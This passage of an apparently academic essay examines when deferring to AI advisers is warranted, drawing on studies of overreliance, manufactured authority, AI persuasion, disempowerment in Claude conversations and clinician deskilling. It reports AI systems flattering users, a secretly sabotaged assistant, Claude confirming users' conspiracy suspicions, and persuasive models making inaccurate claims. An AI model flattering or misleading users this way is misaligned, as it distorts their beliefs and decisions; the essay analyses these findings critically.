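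The benefit of incentives probably doesn't extend to the esoteric questions on which people most need advice. Anyone willing to spend a minute on the bat-and-ball problem can check the answer, but the woman with two prescriptions can't check hers by thinking harder, however much she cares about being right.

Feedback can help even there, by showing people how good an adviser is overall. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each round and adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. But whether a particular piece of advice was true did not itself make them more likely to follow it. The researchers take this as a sign that people may miss subtle clues that a model is wrong, such as a change in its style. They add that prompt, unambiguous feedback may be uncommon in real life and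 rarest where overreliance matters most.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people who thought they knew a subject well were no better than others at judging a model's answers about it. With GPT-3.5, they picked out the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance, and the two groups' calibration errors were almost identical. The researchers recorded how much people thought they knew, and few participants were specialists, so the result doesn't show that expertise is useless. It does suggest that people's feeling of knowing a subject is a poor guide to whether they can supervise an AI on it.

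### Professionals and their audiences

Professionals have more knowledge to check a system against, but they don't all use it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz Assaf and Levina (2022) studied professionals in three departments that had AI tools. Only one department's professionals regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments, and they had developed ways of questioning the AI and relating its claims to their own. Those in the other two left the results out. This would be underreliance only if the results were right often enough to improve their judgments.

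Professionals also influence how much other people defer. In *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, Leonardi and Leavell (2026) drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation to compare two planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation that predicts the effects of planning policies 20 years ahead, down to individual plots of land (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty*, 2026).

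Ocean's planners stressed how detailed and sophisticated the simulation was, showed the public 3D graphics, and talked about what *would* happen. Their audiences came to treat the predictions as reality and saw little need for planners to interpret them. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, limited the detail, and presented the simulation as one tool among several. Their audiences still saw the results as uncertain and relied on the planners' judgment. Leonardi and Leavell call the problem at Ocean "artificial certainty", the illusion that the future is knowable.

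UrbanSim made its most speculative scenarios look as polished as its more reliable predictions. Like the chatbots that rarely hedged their wrong answers, it gave its audience little sign of which results to doubt, so Mountain's planners had to supply the caveats themselves.

But the study measured how certain people felt and whom they listened to, not whether they were right. Nobody can yet check most predictions that look 20 years ahead. It compared only two organisations, so other differences between them might also explain the contrast. Strengthening the planners' authority also wasn't necessarily good for the public. Mountain limited how far laypeople could take part in the modelling, and one of its modellers said he gives officials "what they want". People who see less of a simulation are less likely to be dazzled by it, but they are also less able to notice if the planners have misread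 it.

### Right to defer, and unable to see the failures

The figures from Shaw and Nave's first experiment suggest that participants did not defer too much to the assistant. A right answer from it raised accuracy by 25.2 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. If people behaved the same way with a better or worse assistant, access to one would raise their accuracy on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. An assistant that was right on 90% of the puzzles would raise it by about 21 points. Even the sabotaged assistant used in the experiment helped slightly, since people with access to it averaged about 51% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for those without.

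Participants could not have known about the hidden instructions, and they could reasonably have expected a well-known chatbot to be right much more than half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. But the sabotaged assistant did not help the motivated group, which got 64.2% right unaided and 63.3% with the assistant available. So the same assistant can be worth following for one person but not for another who is willing to work harder.

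Participants could be right to follow the assistant as a general policy and still miss most of its mistakes. They adopted four out of five of the wrong answers they saw. Where checking is quick and a mistake would be serious, that is a reason to criticise them for not checking, even if deferring gave better results than working without the assistant. Where they can't check, missing a mistake may be nobody's fault, but it still matters who is harmed by it.

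Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together. The chatbot is right 99% of the time for 950 of them. It is right only 20% of the time for the other 50, who have a kidney condition that they don't know is relevant. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, and everyone has the same good reason to believe it. If unaided guesses are right 70% of the time, urging all 1,000 to trust the chatbot less would mostly harm the 950. The 50 need the chatbot to ask about their kidneys, because they couldn't tell from its answer that they are the exception.

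## When deference works around a person's reasoning

Developers had trained the tenant's assistant to give answers that users like, so it told him that the deposit was his. It changed his belief without helping him see what the law required. Philosophers call it bypassing when an influence changes what someone believes without engaging her capacity to respond to reasons, and many think bypassing is what makes an influence manipulative. People typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. Encouraging someone to defer also seems to be neither coercion nor rational persuasion. A doctor who says "It's harmless, trust me" doesn't force her patient to believe anything, but she doesn't argue for the diagnosis either.

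An opponent of deference could turn this into an argument:

1. Influence that changes a person's belief while bypassing her rational agency is manipulative.
2. Whoever defers accepts a claim without weighing the reasons for it.
3. So getting people to defer is manipulative.

The argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 2 covers only the reasons for the claim itself. A person who hasn't weighed those may still have weighed reasons for trusting the source. Someone who believes Goldman's mathematics professor but not the nine-year-old is responding to reasons, although he can't assess the claim. So the argument doesn't show that the doctor and every company that promotes a medical chatbot are in the wrong.

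Telling someone something also gives her a reason to believe it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) borrow a contrast from the philosopher Paul Grice. If a friend shows you a seashell, you believe she has one because you can see it. If she only tells you there is one in her pocket, your reason is her word, since by asserting it she commits herself to giving you genuine information. The argument that deference works around a person's reasoning would therefore need a stronger premise, that people who defer respond to no reasons at all. That premise is false of a patient who believes a classifier's verdict after reading how often it was right about people like her.

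### Trust formed in a moment

People usually defer without consulting anything like test results. They trust a doctor because she sounds confident, works in a hospital or treated them well last year, and they rarely ask themselves why. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after a tenth of a second closely matched ratings made with no time limit (a correlation of 0.73). The result shows how quickly people form such judgments, but it doesn't show that the judgments are right.

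If responding to reasons requires conscious deliberation, most ordinary trust in doctors bypasses people's reasoning. But if it doesn't, we need some other way to distinguish a doctor with a reassuring manner from an impostor who has copied it.

Levy argues that quick cues are often real evidence. His *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) is about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. He rejects the assumption, which critics and defenders of nudging both tend to make, that it bypasses reasoning. In one experiment he discusses, 54% of lung specialists who read a description of a patient ordered a CT scan. Among other specialists, who were told that the patient already had a scan on order, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called the difference a bias because they thought the clinical facts alone should settle the matter. Levy replies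 that another qualified physician's decision is evidence too. It is *higher-order* evidence, which bears on what the clinical facts support instead of adding to those facts.

Levy treats defaults and the framing of a choice as implicit recommendations. He adds that it makes sense for people to rely on recommendations more when they are tired or busy, because they are then less able to judge for themselves.

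Whether the specialists were right to leave the scan in place depends on why it was ordered. If the hospital's software ordered a scan for everyone with a cough, the order was no evidence about this patient, though the specialists might have responded in the same way. Levy accepts that people sometimes respond to a recommendation that is no evidence. Candidates at the top of a ballot, for example, gain a small advantage, probably because voters take the order of names as a recommendation, but officials usually set it alphabetically or by lot. He thinks these voters are reasoning from a bad reason, much as people do when they believe a lie, and that nothing has bypassed their reasoning.

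Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, says that nudges typically steer people without giving them reasons, by triggering automatic mechanisms and sometimes biases. He thinks nudges can help people who don't respond to evidence form true beliefs. Levy thinks many of these mechanisms exist to respond to reasons. Even if he is right, a mechanism can work badly when someone gives it the wrong cues.

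The choice of messenger raises the same issue. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy discusses nudges that make people more responsive to evidence, for instance by presenting it through a source they won't reject out of hand. A listener who can't check the evidence has to consider who is presenting it. This answers a critic who could say that the choice of source must work on something other than reason, since evidence has the same weight whoever presents it. Geoff Keeling objected that these nudges don't respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replied that Keeling had shown at most that they *may* threaten autonomy in certain uses and circumstances.

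A health service might ask local doctors to study a chatbot's test results and explain them to patients, who then have reason to trust what the doctors tell them. A company might instead give the chatbot a doctor's name and photograph. Both approaches make patients more likely to believe the chatbot, but only the doctors' explanation depends on how well the chatbot did in its tests.

#### Epistemic vigilance

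Sperber and colleagues give another reason to think that quick trust isn't blind. They argue that people have mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which guard against being misinformed. They compare this vigilance to how we walk down a crowded street. We trust other people not to bump into us, but we also track where they are going, usually without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. In their view, vigilance is the opposite of *blind* trust and helps make ordinary trust possible.

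Some experiments seemed to show that people automatically believe what they are told and check it only later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether these statements were false. In later experiments with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. Children also seem less gullible than people often assume, since by the age of three they tend to prefer informants who have been accurate before.

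So people can accept claims quickly while still monitoring them, but this monitoring may not work on chatbots. Sperber and colleagues think most communication is honest partly because listeners' vigilance gives speakers less to gain from dishonesty. A developer may similarly lose customers when its chatbot makes mistakes, but only if the customers discover them. They are especially likely to miss mistakes in sycophantic answers if Mercier, one of Sperber's coauthors, is right that people more readily accept what fits their beliefs.

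Levy's objection to Goldman's criteria also applies to vigilance. People who trust the wrong sources also filter out some others, so a person's vigilance doesn't show that her trust is well placed.

### Four tests for bypassing

We need a test that allows ordinary trust in doctors but flags the tenant's assistant. The table applies four candidate tests to the three recurring cases and to an emergency patient who trusts a doctor he has never met. "Passes" means that the test finds no bypassing.

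| Test | Emergency patient | Patient with the tested classifier | Woman with two prescriptions | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person consciously weigh reasons for trusting the source? | Usually fails | Passes if she read the results | Probably fails | May pass |
| Would the person stop deferring if the source became unreliable? | Partly passes | Mostly passes | Fails | Fails |
| Did the cues of authority depend on the source's reliability? | Passes | Passes | Mostly fails | Fails |
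| Would the person endorse the influence once someone explained it? | Passes | Passes | Probably fails | Probably fails |

**Conscious deliberation** is too strict a requirement for the emergency patient, who has no time to deliberate. It would also count much of what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender as bypassing reasoning, even where trusting the assistant was a good policy. But it is too lenient in the tenant's case. He might spend an evening considering the assistant's assured tone and detailed answers and conclude that it deserves his trust, though deliberating doesn't make those cues more reliable. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* mentions research on witnesses in which people relied on signs of confidence even when the testimony contained contradictions and fallacies.

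**Sensitivity** fits the cases better. If the classifier became less accurate, the patient probably wouldn't notice, but the clinic might notice and withdraw it, and then she would stop deferring. If the chatbot became worse at drug interactions, its answers could be just as prompt and clear, and the woman would keep believing them.

But any source could become unreliable in a way nobody would notice. The emergency patient might stop trusting a doctor who contradicted herself, but not one who lied well. Sperber and colleagues report that even trained people find it hard to detect lies from behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds. Nobody could trust anyone if trust had to be sensitive to skilful lying. A reasonable version of the test would ask only about common kinds of failure, and people could disagree about which those are.

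Sensitivity also measures how good someone's trust is, whatever caused it, so the woman with two prescriptions fails the test even if nobody did anything to win her trust.

The third test concerns **the origin of the cues**, meaning how the signs of authority came about rather than what went on in the hearer's mind. The emergency doctor wears a badge because the hospital checked her training. If the classifier had been worse, its published results would have been worse too. But the tenant's answer depended on what he hoped to hear.

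The woman's case is less clear-cut, because assured wording is slightly related to accuracy. Sadi and colleagues found hedges more often in wrong answers than in right ones. On their figures, the lack of a hedge should multiply a reader's odds that an answer is right by about 1.18, which would raise her confidence from 50% to 54%. If assured wording raises the woman's confidence from 50% to 90%, it influences her far more than it should.

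This test also explains why the source of an order mattered in the case of the lung specialists. An order depended on the patient's condition if a colleague placed it after examining the patient, but not if software placed it for everybody.

Reliability here must include honesty as well as skill. Sperber and colleagues say a reliable informant must be competent and benevolent, where being benevolent means intending to share what she knows. A doctor's badge is good evidence of her training but not of her honesty, since she would wear the same badge if a drug company were paying her to recommend its products.

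The **endorsement** test is how the person would react to learning why she believed what she did. If the patient learned that she trusted the classifier because of its results on similar people, she would have no reason to change her mind. The woman with two prescriptions might well change hers if she learned that she had trusted an untested chatbot because it answered promptly and clearly. The tenant might say that he likes having an assistant on his side, but he would then be endorsing it as company. The test should be whether he still accepts its answer as a guide to the law.

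The philosopher John Doris uses a similar test to decide when an influence undermines someone's agency. Levy objects that the test relies on ordinary people's opinions about what counts as a reason, which can be wrong. For example, a lung specialist might be embarrassed to learn that an existing order had swayed him, even though Levy thinks the order was good evidence.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuaded people less when they were told of its persuasive intent, even though 95.7% of its claims scored above the researchers' threshold for accuracy. Some of its influence therefore depended on people not being told of that intent. Participants may have been right to discount accurate claims, since a persuader can mislead with true statements by leaving out those that favour the other side, but they may also have discounted the claims too much.

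A better question is whether someone would be *right* to keep trusting the source after the explanation. That depends largely on whether the cues tracked the source's reliability, so the third test mostly answers it. The fourth is still a useful practical check. If a company expects users to stop trusting its chatbot once they learn how it won their trust, the company probably isn't relying on good evidence to win it.

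Even the third test isn't enough by itself to identify manipulation. When officials order the candidates on a ballot at random, the order can influence voters even though it has nothing to do with the candidates' quality, but nobody has manipulated the voters. Premise 1 of the original argument has the same problem, because an influence can bypass someone's reasoning by accident.

### Manipulating people with good reasons

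In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects the popular view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. That view is the converse of premise 1, so Gorin could be right even if premise 1 is true. If he is right, showing that deference engages people's reasoning isn't enough to clear those who encourage it of manipulation.

In one of Gorin's cases, a politician who doubts the truth of Scripture quotes it to win over religious voters. His plan depends on their reasoning, since it works only if they infer that he is like them. He may be subverting that reasoning with a bad reason disguised as a good one, but Gorin argues that manipulation doesn't require bad reasons, because manipulators care about whether a reason works, and sometimes a good one works best.

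In Gorin's clearest case, "Trust Me", a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily verify. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating you all along, although he engaged your reasoning fully and everything he told you was helpful.

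Gorin adds that you had no reason to withhold your trust, because the man's departure meant he would never tell the lie. That seems to rely on hindsight. While he was advising you, he intended to lie, and you would have wanted to know that before relying on him. His advice was good evidence of his competence, but he would have given the same advice whether or not he meant to stay honest. So he can fail the third test, provided it covers honesty as well as skill. This saves the view Gorin attacks only if keeping relevant evidence from someone counts as subverting her reasoning.

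Levy and Gorin would disagree about another case. A doctor thinks that treating a 90-year-old woman would be futile and that other patients need the resources more. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides against it. Gorin thinks the doctor exploits a flaw in her reasoning. On Levy's account, she may have reasonably taken his wording as a recommendation. She would then have assumed that he was advising her on how to achieve her own aims, though he knew she wanted every chance of living longer. He manipulated her on either account, but Levy's makes it easier to see how someone could also manipulate a person who reasons well.

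In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, because many of the shortcuts that nudges rely on are good rules, and people can depart from them when they see a better way to reason. The danger is that the designer of a nudge can therefore count on people to guide themselves towards the designer's ends.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* defines manipulation by the manipulator's reasons for choosing a means of influence. This definition fits Gorin's examples and suggests that someone *manufactures* authority when they choose signs of reliability because those signs win trust, without caring whether the source deserves it.

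### Whose fault it is

Manufacturing authority is the influencer's fault. The user's fault is credulity, which is deferring without adequate reason when she could have known better. Either can occur without the other:

| | Someone manipulates the user | Nobody manipulates the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Deference is warranted** | A patient trusts a classifier because of published results that its makers forged well enough to fool the regulator | A patient trusts a classifier because of genuine published results |
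| **Deference is unwarranted** | A man trusts an untested chatbot because its makers gave it the name and photograph of a doctor he could easily have looked up | A woman trusts an untested chatbot because it answers clearly, although its makers warn her not to use it for medical advice |

The patient who reads forged results has done everything we could reasonably ask of her. Her deference is warranted because warrant depends on what she can know about the source. The makers are entirely at fault. "Trust Me" belongs in the same category, though there the trust happens to lead to true beliefs.

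The man who trusts the chatbot that displays a doctor's photograph shares the fault with its makers. His carelessness doesn't excuse them, since they were counting on it. How much we should blame him depends on what was at stake and how easily he could have checked.

In the last cell, the makers gave a clear warning and the user ignored it, but a warning doesn't always excuse the makers. A company is still manufacturing authority if it prints the warning in small type and designs everything else about the chatbot to make people forget it.

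The tenant's deference was unwarranted, but whether anyone manipulated him depends on what his assistant's developers knew and did. If they trained it on users' ratings without realising that this would reward flattery, they were careless. If they discovered that it flattered people and kept it that way because flattered users came back, they chose flattery for its effect and ignored whether it was accurate, which is close to Gorin's description of a manipulator. The tenant's evidence could be identical in both cases.

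### What changes people's minds in experiments

Persuasion experiments offer some evidence about whether AI systems change people's minds by informing them or by seeming to know a lot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and others randomly assigned prompts to language models and compared how many factual claims each prompt produced with how well it persuaded people. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the main finding was that factual richness mattered more than tailoring messages to individuals or using larger models. However, the prompts and models that persuaded people most produced less accurate claims.

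Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers paid elite competitive debaters to study the issues in advance. These debaters shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

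The researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

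These figures don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. A comparison of 13 averages shows only a correlation, and the restriction changed the length and speed of the AI's messages as well as their content. But a confident tone doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, though also fewer hedges, and its advantage was no smaller after the researchers adjusted for both.

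Accuracy seems to have mattered little to the participants. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Any mechanisms people have for epistemic vigilance weren't detecting false claims in these conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little support. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The researchers can't determine from their data which of these explanations is right.

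On the first two explanations, the AI engages people's reasoning, but people can still be deferring to it. A participant can hardly check 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour, so even if she follows the argument perfectly, she is mostly taking the AI's word for its premises. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4), which fits this reading.

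The third explanation is that people treat the quantity of information as a cue of authority. Like fluency, quantity is a weaker cue than it used to be, because a language model can produce dozens of claims whether or not they are true.

A follow-up is weak evidence against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if long, rapid messages had prevented participants from thinking, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Most of the AI's effect had gone, but the share that remained was at least as large as the human persuaders'.

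This kind of persuasion doesn't require false claims. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and nearly all of them met the accuracy threshold. Its researchers suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without becoming less accurate, though they tested only one model. In the comparison with human persuaders, some models were more accurate on average than the people, and others were far less accurate.

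Since participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on those who build and deploy it. It would be unfair to call a participant credulous for missing a false statistic that almost nobody would have caught, but a campaign is to blame if it instructs a model to produce as many claims as possible without checking whether they are true.

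## What deference does to epistemic autonomy

A dermatologist could have good reasons each time she defers to a lesion classifier and still, after a few years, be worse at reading lesions. Many people feel that such a habit costs her something even if nobody has manipulated her. Philosophers usually describe the loss as one of epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs. Jäger suggests that a theory of epistemic authority should balance rational deference against this ideal. It is hard to say where the balance lies, because people use "autonomy" for at least three different things:

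- Self-reliance is working things out for oneself instead of taking somebody's word.
- Self-governance is deciding for oneself whom to trust, and about what.
- Retained control is keeping the ability to check a source and to stop trusting it.

A patient who reads how a classifier performed in tests and then believes its verdict on a lesion gives up self-reliance, but she still decides for herself whether to trust it. She also keeps control as long as she can have someone else examine the lesion. A clinic might compare several classifiers carefully, choose the best, and then dismiss everyone who could read a lesion without it. Its managers would have chosen well which classifier to trust, but they would have lost the means of checking whether that trust was justified.

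### Self-reliance as an ideal

In a 2006 paper, Elizabeth Fricker considers an ideal knower who takes nobody's word for anything. She allows that a being with much greater powers could live up to this ideal, but humans who tried would have to give up most of their beliefs, including nearly all of history and science. Fricker thinks it is rational to accept what someone says if we recognise they are better placed to know, provided we use our own judgment about whom to trust. She therefore drops self-reliance as a goal for humans but keeps self-governance.

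Zagzebski goes further and argues that a fully self-reliant person is inconsistent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has to trust her own faculties before she has evidence that they are reliable, because she needs them to gather the evidence.
2. When she reflects on this, she trusts them most when she is using them conscientiously.
3. Those same faculties tell her that other people have similar ones and often use them just as conscientiously.
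4. So, unless she can point to a relevant difference, consistency commits her to trusting other people to some extent.
5. If she conscientiously judges that someone else is more likely to be right than she is, trusting herself means believing that person.

On this view, a patient who believes a good doctor is following her own judgment. If she refused to believe him because the belief wouldn't be properly hers, she would be distrusting her own judgment that he knows better.

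Step 4 seems the weakest. People can't form beliefs without using their own faculties, but they can without relying on their neighbours' opinions, so trusting oneself may differ in a relevant way from trusting others. Fricker, who denies any rational presumption that others are trustworthy, would reject this step. But she could accept something like step 5, which requires only a judgment that the other person is better placed.

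An AI classifier doesn't have faculties like ours and doesn't try to find the truth, so steps 3 and 4 give no reason to trust it. Step 5 can still apply if the classifier has a good record. Self-governance can therefore *require* a patient to defer to a well-tested classifier, but it gives her no reason to trust an untested chatbot.

### What deferring can't provide

Even well-placed trust may not give a person understanding. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes two ways a belief can be justified. The justification is *reliabilist* if the belief comes from a source that is usually right, and *reflective* if the believer grasps the reasons for it. Hila's example is the existence of transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to compare the sizes of infinite collections. Someone can learn from a mathematician that these numbers exist, but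 only someone who understands the proof has the highest kind of justification.

Believing an explanation is not enough to understand it, and the usual reason given is that understanding is partly an ability. Suppose an engineer tells you that a bridge stands because its arches carry the load to the banks. You can believe this and still not know what would happen if one arch cracked. Someone who understands the bridge can work that out. A chatbot can help you gain this ability by explaining the forces step by step, but you have to follow the steps yourself, and once you do, you are no longer simply deferring.

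This is a real drawback of deference, but it doesn't make deference irrational. Hila himself points out that commuters rely on structural engineers, who in turn rely on equations they didn't establish themselves. The drawback is also easy to exaggerate, because it arises only if the person would otherwise have come to understand the subject. The woman with two prescriptions wasn't going to learn pharmacology, but a pharmacy student who asks a chatbot the same question might lose something, since she is supposed to be learning how to answer it.

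### How hard it is to change one's mind

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, is concerned with something closer to retained control. By epistemic agency he means the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs. He adapts an example about Claire, who grew up in a racist environment, came to believe that white people are superior, and later learns that there is no scientific evidence for this. She now wants to give up the belief. Coeckelbergh describes three ways in which AI could make that harder:

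- Someone could use AI to target her with racist propaganda.
- Algorithms that select what she sees could leave her in a bubble where she rarely meets opposing views.
- AI could make statistics more readily available than causal explanations. Claire might see a correlation between skin colour and success in her society and take it as support for her old belief, though neither causes the other.

She is still free to change her mind, but doing so takes more effort than keeping the belief. Coeckelbergh worries that this leads to a kind of "epistemic laziness", in which people settle for whatever information comes most easily. He is concerned about obstacles to reconsidering a belief when a person wants to. He doesn't ask people to question all their beliefs all the time, and he accepts that some moments are wrong for it.

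Coeckelbergh's argument is mainly about social media, and he offers no measurements. A chatbot that agrees with whatever Claire seems to believe could keep her in a bubble. But a chatbot could also make it much easier for her to revise her old belief, since she could ask for the evidence against it and get an answer in seconds, without admitting the belief to anyone she knows. His argument is therefore more a reason to avoid certain kinds of adviser and keep several sources than a reason not to defer.

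### Distortion in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what chatbots do in practice by using an automated system to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. If she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, for example, a chatbot could mislead her about what lives there, pressure her into ranking the economy above the forest, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

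A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured *potential* for disempowerment, which a conversation can have without doing harm. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to prescription drugs and shapes his understanding of his own health. Whether this disempowers the patient depends on how the doctor uses this power. The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as expressions of regret.

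| What the researchers found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs were actually distorted | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs of actions against the user's own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

They found no signs of actual distortion in value judgments. The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day in the first row. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

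Sharma and colleagues think the rates of actual distortion are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That seems right, but the AI model that rated the conversations could have erred in either direction. Its ratings were within one severity level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "severe" rating as a match for a human's "moderate".

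Claude distorted users' beliefs most often by agreeing with them, and less often by making things up. In the worst group of conversations, it confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or governments were conspiring against them, and the suspicions grew as the conversation went on. In another group, users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Developers who train on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to, as the developers of the tenant's assistant did.

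But the study measures disempowerment, which its researchers define by what happens to a person, not what she is capable of. They say that deferring isn't disempowering in itself. Under their definition, someone who defers for excellent reasons and gets a rare wrong answer is disempowered to that extent, even though she governed her trust well. The definition also excludes people who never think for themselves, if their chatbot tells them the truth and respects their values. The low rates are therefore some reassurance about harm within single conversations, but they are little evidence of whether users keep the ability to check what they are told.

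Some users treated Claude as having authority over them, in extreme cases calling it "Master" and asking permission for everyday decisions. This was rare. But among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual disempowerment were more common the more authority the user gave Claude. The correlation doesn't show that giving Claude authority caused the disempowerment, since people in trouble may be more likely both to give it authority and to be disempowered.

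### When deferring becomes a habit

A habit of deferring can be a mistake even if each act of deference is warranted. Suppose a radiologist's AI system is right more often than she is. On any given X-ray, she does best to accept its diagnosis, and one missed chance to practise hardly matters. But if she accepts a thousand diagnoses without looking closely at the X-rays, she may become worse at noticing the system's errors. She can't see this harm by considering only whether to believe the system about a single X-ray.

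The best-known evidence of such an effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark possible growths on the screen in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

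The researchers used existing records and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else could explain the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for this, but other differences could remain. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The number of *advanced* adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though these were too rare for the study to rule out a decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that AI makes clinicians lose skill and found only this study.

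A later Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Each doctor served as his or her own comparison, though again without random assignment. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more:

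| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The researchers had expected doctors to do better with AI and to keep the improvement afterwards. The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but their results after they stopped using it were almost the same as before they started, once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. The study therefore found no lasting gain or loss of skill from using AI, though it could have missed a modest effect because three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

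The experienced doctors' results are weaker evidence against the Polish findings than they seem. Their detection rate didn't rise when they had AI, perhaps because some of them distrusted it or found its alerts annoying. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI would have had little reason to stop looking carefully themselves. The results are also statistically compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six that Budzyń and colleagues found.

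Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies can be reconciled if the effect is temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, so if AI caused the fall in their unaided detection, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. Another study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that doctors' eyes travelled less when AI was on. Such a change in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would also mean that regular practice without the system isn't enough to prevent the problem. The doctors' unaided detection fell even though they had to judge each of the AI's marks for themselves, which gives some reason to doubt Lange's hope that people who weigh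 an AI's output against their own reasons will keep their expertise.

Even if AI did cause the fall in unaided detection, a patient has good reason to want it switched on for her own examination. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points, though the trials could overstate the benefit if the doctors were already less careful on days without AI. The patients harmed would be those whose doctors examine them without it. Hospitals therefore have reason to keep measuring how well doctors do unaided, which is how the Polish researchers noticed the fall.

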